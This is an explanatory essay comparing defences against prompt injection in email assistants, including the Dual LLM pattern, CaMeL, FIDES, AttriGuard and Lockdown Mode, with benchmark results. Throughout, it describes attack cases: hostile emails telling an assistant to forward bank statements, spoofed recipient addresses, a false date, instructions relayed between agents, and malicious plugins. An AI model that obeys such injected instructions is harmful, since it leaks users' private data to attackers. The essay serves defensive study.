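Progent limits what an assistant may do, but it doesn't track where the text in an outgoing message came from. Other designs track this or keep email text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. To compare these designs, suppose a user asks an assistant to find the lease date in their landlord's email and send it to their sister. The same inbox contains a hostile email that also mentions the lease, so a search will find it. The hostile email contains instructions to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger.

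### One model that reads and acts

In the usual design, a single model handles the whole task. It searches the mailbox for the lease and retrieves both the landlord's message and the hostile one. Both are then in the same conversation as the user's request when the model chooses its next tool call. The model has permission to send mail because the task requires it, so only its training can keep it from following the hostile email and forwarding the bank statements.

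*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants of this kind on AgentDojo. The most effective attacks succeeded about 33% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 22% against Llama 3.3 70B, both without added defences. Newer models resist these particular attacks much better.

### A reader that can return only a date

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives the text of an email. A quarantined model reads the email but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, carries out the tool calls and passes data between the models.

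The lease request would go like this:

1. The privileged model reads the request and asks the controller to find the landlord's email about the lease.
2. The controller runs the search and stores the result under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model sees only the name.
3. The controller gives the stored text to the quarantined model and asks it for the lease date.
4. The controller checks that the answer is a date and stores it as $VAR2.
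5. The privileged model tells the controller to send $VAR2 to the sister, whose address is in the user's contacts.

Willison's design accounts for the possibility that the hostile email takes complete control of the quarantined model. That model can't send anything, the controller rejects any answer that isn't a date, and the privileged model never receives the instruction about bank statements.

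A date is easy to handle because software can check it. A summary could contain a prompt injection, so the privileged model must never see it. The controller shows it directly to the user instead. Images and links can leak data, as in EchoLeak, so Willison also rules out those that point to unapproved sites. Plain text could still persuade a user to copy private data into an attacker's website.

Some experimental evidence supports using one component to plan and another to read untrusted text. *The Framing Gap* (2026) compared defences against reworded prompt injections and found that 32.5% succeeded against SecAlign, which trains a model to resist them, while none succeeded when planning and reading were separated.

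Researchers at Google DeepMind found a weakness in Willison's design in 2025. Suppose the sister has a new email address, and the user tells the assistant to look for it in her latest message. The quarantined model must now extract an address as well as a date, and a hostile email among the search results could make it return the attacker's address instead. The controller would accept that address because it is valid, and the assistant would make the tool calls the user wanted but send the message to the attacker.

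### A program written before any mail is read

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, released in 2025, was designed to fix this. It keeps the two models, but the privileged one writes a complete program before any software opens the mailbox. Simplified, the program for the lease might be:

```
mail   = search_mail(sender="landlord", topic="lease")
date   = ask_quarantined_model("Find the lease date", mail, type=Date)
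sister = look_up_contact("sister")
send_mail(to=sister, body=date)
```

An interpreter, the software that runs the program, records how each value came about. Every value carries tags for its sources and for the people who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that checks the call, its inputs and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

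| Value | Source | Use under a sensible policy |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord's email | Outside sender | Material for the quarantined model to read |
| Lease date | Derived from the email | Body of the message, but not its recipient |
| Sister's address | User's contacts | Recipient |

If the sister's address came from an email instead, its tag would show that. In the version Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the system sends mail to known, trusted addresses without asking the user and can ask for approval before sending to any other address.

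Microsoft's FIDES uses similar labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out how they combine. Anything derived partly from untrusted data counts as untrusted. If a value *z* combines *x* and *y*, only people who may read both may read *z*:

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

A confidentiality rule can then allow a message with content *d* to go to recipients *R* only if

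*R* ⊆ readers(*d*)

On its own, this rule could block the lease request. If an email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients, as Costa and colleagues suggest, the sister isn't one of them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this, which is to allow a message if its recipients may already read the content or if the decision to send it came only from trusted material. The sister can then receive the date because the user asked for it to be sent, but the stranger can't receive the bank statements because that request came from the hostile email.

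FIDES also differs from CaMeL by planning one step at a time. It hides untrusted text from the planning model. The model can open the text, but the whole conversation then counts as untrusted and the rules block most consequential actions. The planning model can avoid this by asking the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email proposes a meeting. A policy can accept the answer because a yes or no cannot contain an instruction.

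### The exact guarantee and its assumptions

CaMeL's central guarantee limits which tool calls can happen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. The assistant can follow only a plan that depends on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the descriptions of its tools. An email can influence which branch of the plan the interpreter takes, but it can't add one. For example, the lease program contains one call that sends mail, and no email can add a second. The policies separately restrict what data each call may carry and who may receive it.

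This differs in kind from a low attack success rate, because it holds however persuasive the email is and however many the attacker sends. It does depend on several assumptions:

- **The request really comes from the user.** If the user pastes in text that an attacker wrote, the planner treats it as the user's own.
- **The tools are honest.** A hostile plugin such as postmark-mcp could still add a hidden recipient after the interpreter had approved the call.
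- **The labels and policies are right.** A policy that lets any data go to any address protects nothing.
- **The interpreter tracks every dependency.** A value that wrongly keeps a "trusted" tag can pass a check it should fail.

CaMeL's code doesn't fully meet the last of these. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands prove, for a small formal language, that changes to untrusted data can't affect any value that tests as trusted, and they apply the result to a CaMeL-style planner. But according to Peters-Gill and colleagues, they also found that CaMeL's actual interpreter misses some indirect dependencies. If an untrusted value decides whether the program changes a variable, the variable can keep its trusted tag even though its final value depends on untrusted data.

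FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which rules out direct flows of data to people who shouldn't have it. It doesn't cover what an observer can work out from the choice, order or timing of tool calls. Suppose the user asks the assistant to write to the landlord if the lease ends before June and to the sister otherwise. Whoever gets the message learns something about the date, even if the message is blank. Radware's ZombieAgent attack leaked data in a similar way. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee but judged it too restrictive, because it would forbid almost any visible action after the assistant had read something private.

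### Tasks lost and time added

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against a single unprotected model and never against FIDES with its policies on. With the policies off, 21 succeeded, because nothing stopped the planner from opening hostile text and acting on it.

The protection cost a good deal of ordinary work. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

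| Tasks | One model, no policies | One model with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Policies alone severely limit most kinds of work, because a single model becomes untrusted as soon as it reads an email. Hiding the email's text from the model makes some of that work possible again, and using a stronger model restores more. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with a weaker model.

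The perfect security score is partly due to the test set-up. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. That gives a clean test of the mechanism, but a company labelling real mailboxes wouldn't know in advance where attackers will put their text.

He et al. ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with two models. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL was slow and failed about a third of the tasks.

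| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL | Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | Llama 3.3 70B, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 58% | 38% | 60% | 37% |
| Average time per task under attack | 11 seconds | 165 seconds | 14 seconds | 105 seconds |
| Average input tokens under attack | 11,924 | 126,572 | 22,770 | 89,720 |

Tokens are the fragments of text a model processes, and customers usually pay by the token. He and his colleagues developed a competing defence, so they had a reason to emphasise CaMeL's costs. Both models are also old now.

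In a newer study, published in October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues used five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and divided each job among several agents that each ran CaMeL. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by an average of 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models evidently write better plans, though the loss is still substantial.

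Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured how much protection these models needed. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks adapted from AgentDojo, and Fable 5 followed 1.5% of them. On this test, isolation adds almost no protection for the best models. They warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune. The case for isolation depends on stronger attacks designed for a particular model, which a fixed benchmark doesn't contain.

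Most of the lost tasks failed because the assistant had committed to a plan before seeing any data. If the landlord's email says only that the date is in the attached contract, an ordinary assistant opens the attachment, but a CaMeL program can do so only if its plan already allowed for that. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL also wastes work because it checks each tool call just before it happens, so a plan that breaks a rule in its last step fails after all the earlier steps have run. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan against some rules beforehand and asks the model to repair any violations.

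### A correct plan with a false date

CaMeL can't guarantee that the lease date is correct. If the search returns both emails, the quarantined model may take the date from the hostile one, and the program will send it to the sister as planned. The type check won't catch a false date, because it only confirms that the answer is a date. Searching only for mail from the landlord's address is safer if the mail service verifies senders, but it doesn't help if an attacker has broken into the landlord's account.

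Costa and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in FIDES, where an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. A stricter policy could require a message's content to be trusted as well. In the lease example, this would block the task, because the date appears only in an outside email.

The labels offer a partial remedy. Before sending the date, the assistant could show the user which message it came from, and a user who saw an unfamiliar sender might cancel. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing this kind of information on approval screens but leave the design of those screens to future work.

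### Requests that don't fit a fixed plan

Suppose the user instead says, "Deal with whatever my landlord's message asks." The planner can't write a program for this in advance, because the steps depend on the email. In their tests, He and colleagues leave out such requests altogether. They argue that a user who asks an assistant to complete a to-do list has authorised whatever is on it, so an attacker who can edit the list only has to add an item.

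How much this matters depends on the task. By Costa and colleagues' count, only 5% of AgentDojo's email, calendar and file tasks required a sequence of actions that depended on what the assistant read, compared with 44% of its banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

FIDES can handle some of these requests by having the quarantined model read the email and choose from a fixed list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the message. A hostile email could still cause the model to choose the wrong action, but only from that list.

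Kolluri and colleagues' system, Prudentia, also lets the user approve a whole email. If a harmless message contains ten tasks, the user can approve the message once instead of approving ten separate actions. But this removes the isolation for that message, so everything in it gains the user's authority, including hidden text that the user never saw.

### When agents pass work to each other

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work on the same task, even if each one runs CaMeL correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a main agent, a database agent and a messaging agent. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but a database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider.

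The first two agents followed their plans. The main agent then included the summary, which contained the planted instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a plan that included an extra email. Peters-Gill and colleagues address this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, so the receiving planner never reads the data. In their tests of 949 attacks per model, this cut the average success rate from 0.2% to zero.

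An assistant that operates a webmail page through the screen normally looks at the page before every click, which isolation rules out. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write responses to many possible screens in advance. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo, and the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

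An attacker could still make the assistant follow a branch of its plan that the planner had written for another purpose. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the assistant clicked on it because its plan said to dismiss such notices. Policies do little to prevent this, since the screen position of a click doesn't show what the click will do.

### Keeping plugins apart

CaMeL and FIDES assume that tools are not malicious, so they don't cover a malicious weather plugin that gets mail through a legitimate Gmail plugin. IsolateGPT addresses that problem. *CARI* (2026) describes it as running untrusted extensions in isolated execution contexts. Such separation can keep the weather plugin's description away from the model that reads mail, and keep the mail out of the conversation the weather plugin runs in.

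An isolated design must still let some data through to be useful. If a user asks for the forecast at the destination in a flight confirmation email, the weather plugin needs the city but not the booking reference. Isolation creates a point where data can be checked before it passes, but someone still has to decide which data to allow.

Many people now run agents with much weaker boundaries. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and two related platforms with five models and 406 attack tasks. In OpenClaw, add-on instructions share one context with the user's request and the files the agent reads, and plugins run inside the main program with all its privileges. Malicious plugins succeeded every time on the platforms that hadn't been hardened against them, regardless of the model. Separate conversations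 wouldn't stop such a plugin, because its code can reach the agent's credentials directly.

SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with extra defences, cut the overall attack success rate for GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%, partly by removing features, including the loading of plugins bundled with add-on instructions. With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was about 22% on every platform, so the extra defences made almost no difference.

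### The Rule of Two and Lockdown Mode

Some defences can be applied without new software for tracking data. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes one, the "Agents Rule of Two", which Meta published on 31 October 2025 and which draws on Willison's lethal trifecta and a rule from Google's Chrome team. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in any one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should have human supervision.

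A mail assistant always has private data, so it has to give up one of the other two properties. It could read strangers' emails and show the user the lease date without being able to send anything. Or it could send mail after reading only material that no outsider can write, which would exclude the landlord's email. The rule also covers changes such as deleting messages, which the trifecta does not. It is coarser than CaMeL, which completes the whole lease task by using one model to plan the actions without access to the email and a separate model, which can't act, to read it.

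OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that restricts the outbound channel by limiting many of the tools that can connect to the web or outside services, so users lose some useful features (OpenAI, *Lockdown Mode* help page). Chowdhry (2026) reports in *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data Exfiltration Risks* that OpenAI began offering it to eligible personal accounts, including free ones, in June 2026. It is therefore available to far more people than the research systems, and users don't have to write any policies.

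Lockdown Mode doesn't prevent a false lease date. Blocking can also miss a channel, as when the designers of ChatGPT's sandbox overlooked the package service that Check Point used. OpenAI attaches a warning to features that keep their network access. Its *Elevated Risk labels* explains that some of these features bring risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address.

### Guessing what caused a tool call

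AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, lets one model read mail and plan as it goes, then tries to identify what caused each tool call the model proposes. Another model rewrites the outside text to make it less commanding, and AttriGuard runs the first model again with the rewritten text and the same history. An instruction to send a report, for example, becomes a statement that the text contains that instruction. If the first model still proposes an equivalent call, AttriGuard attributes the call to the user's request and allows it. Otherwise, AttriGuard blocks the original call.

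In the lease example, the message to the sister should appear in both runs because the user asked for it. The attempt to forward bank statements should appear only in the run with the original text. A false date would probably get through, since the rewriting aims to preserve facts and AttriGuard cannot verify them.

AttriGuard and CaMeL both held the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks to 0%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, AttriGuard completed 67% of ordinary tasks, against 38% for CaMeL, and took 32 seconds per task instead of 165. Gemini with no defence completed 58%, but with only 92 tasks, AttriGuard's lead over it could easily be chance.

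AttriGuard offers no guarantee, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Language models do the rewriting and settle doubtful comparisons between the two runs, and an attacker can try to mislead them too. An automated attacker with full knowledge of the defence and 200 tries at each of 61 cases succeeded in four cases with Gemini (6.6%) and six with Llama (9.8%). The other defences in the same test failed in 25% to 82% of cases. The test didn't include CaMeL, so it doesn't show how AttriGuard and CaMeL compare against such an attacker.

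The choice between them depends on how much harm a failure would do. For someone whose assistant files newsletters and answers invitations, a defence that fails rarely, and only against a well-informed attacker, may be enough. A law firm whose mailbox holds clients' papers has more reason to want a limit that doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

### Whether people will accept the inconvenience

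Willison called his own two-model design "pretty bad" in 2023, because it would be hard to build without mistakes and worse to use. He was much more enthusiastic about CaMeL, but still worried about its policies. The CaMeL paper lists the need for users to write and maintain these policies as a limitation. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble with such rules himself. Overly strict policies would also bring back approval fatigue.

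Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to isolated assistants, because they must finish tasks without help while unprotected assistants may do anything without asking. In practice, many agents ask for approval before any consequential action, whereas an isolated assistant needs to ask only when it can't establish that an action complies with the policy.

Kolluri and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. An ordinary assistant that asked before every consequential action finished 24% of the tasks without needing an approval. FIDES finished 50% and Prudentia 59%. Over all the tasks they completed, the ordinary assistant needed about 48 approvals and FIDES about 19. People should also answer more carefully when they get fewer requests, given how quickly the testers in Anthropic's study lost concentration. However, Kolluri and colleagues simulated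 the approvals and assumed that a person would always recognise an attack.

Their argument is strongest against products that ask users to approve everything, which Claude Code no longer does by default. Compared with an assistant that rarely asks, CaMeL would seem slow and inflexible, and users would not see its advantage until an attack came.

These designs may also become less inconvenient. Nearly all of AgentDojo's email, calendar and file tasks could in principle follow a plan that doesn't depend on what the emails say, but FIDES with GPT-4o completed only 59% of them. Much of that gap comes from the model's mistakes in handling hidden values, and better models should make fewer of them. But the benchmark's designers chose those tasks, and people with a crowded inbox may mostly want an assistant to deal with whatever is in it, which does depend on what the emails say.

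OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* presents Lockdown Mode as an optional setting for "higher-risk users". Everyone else keeps the convenience of working without the restrictions, and the exposure, unless they turn it on.
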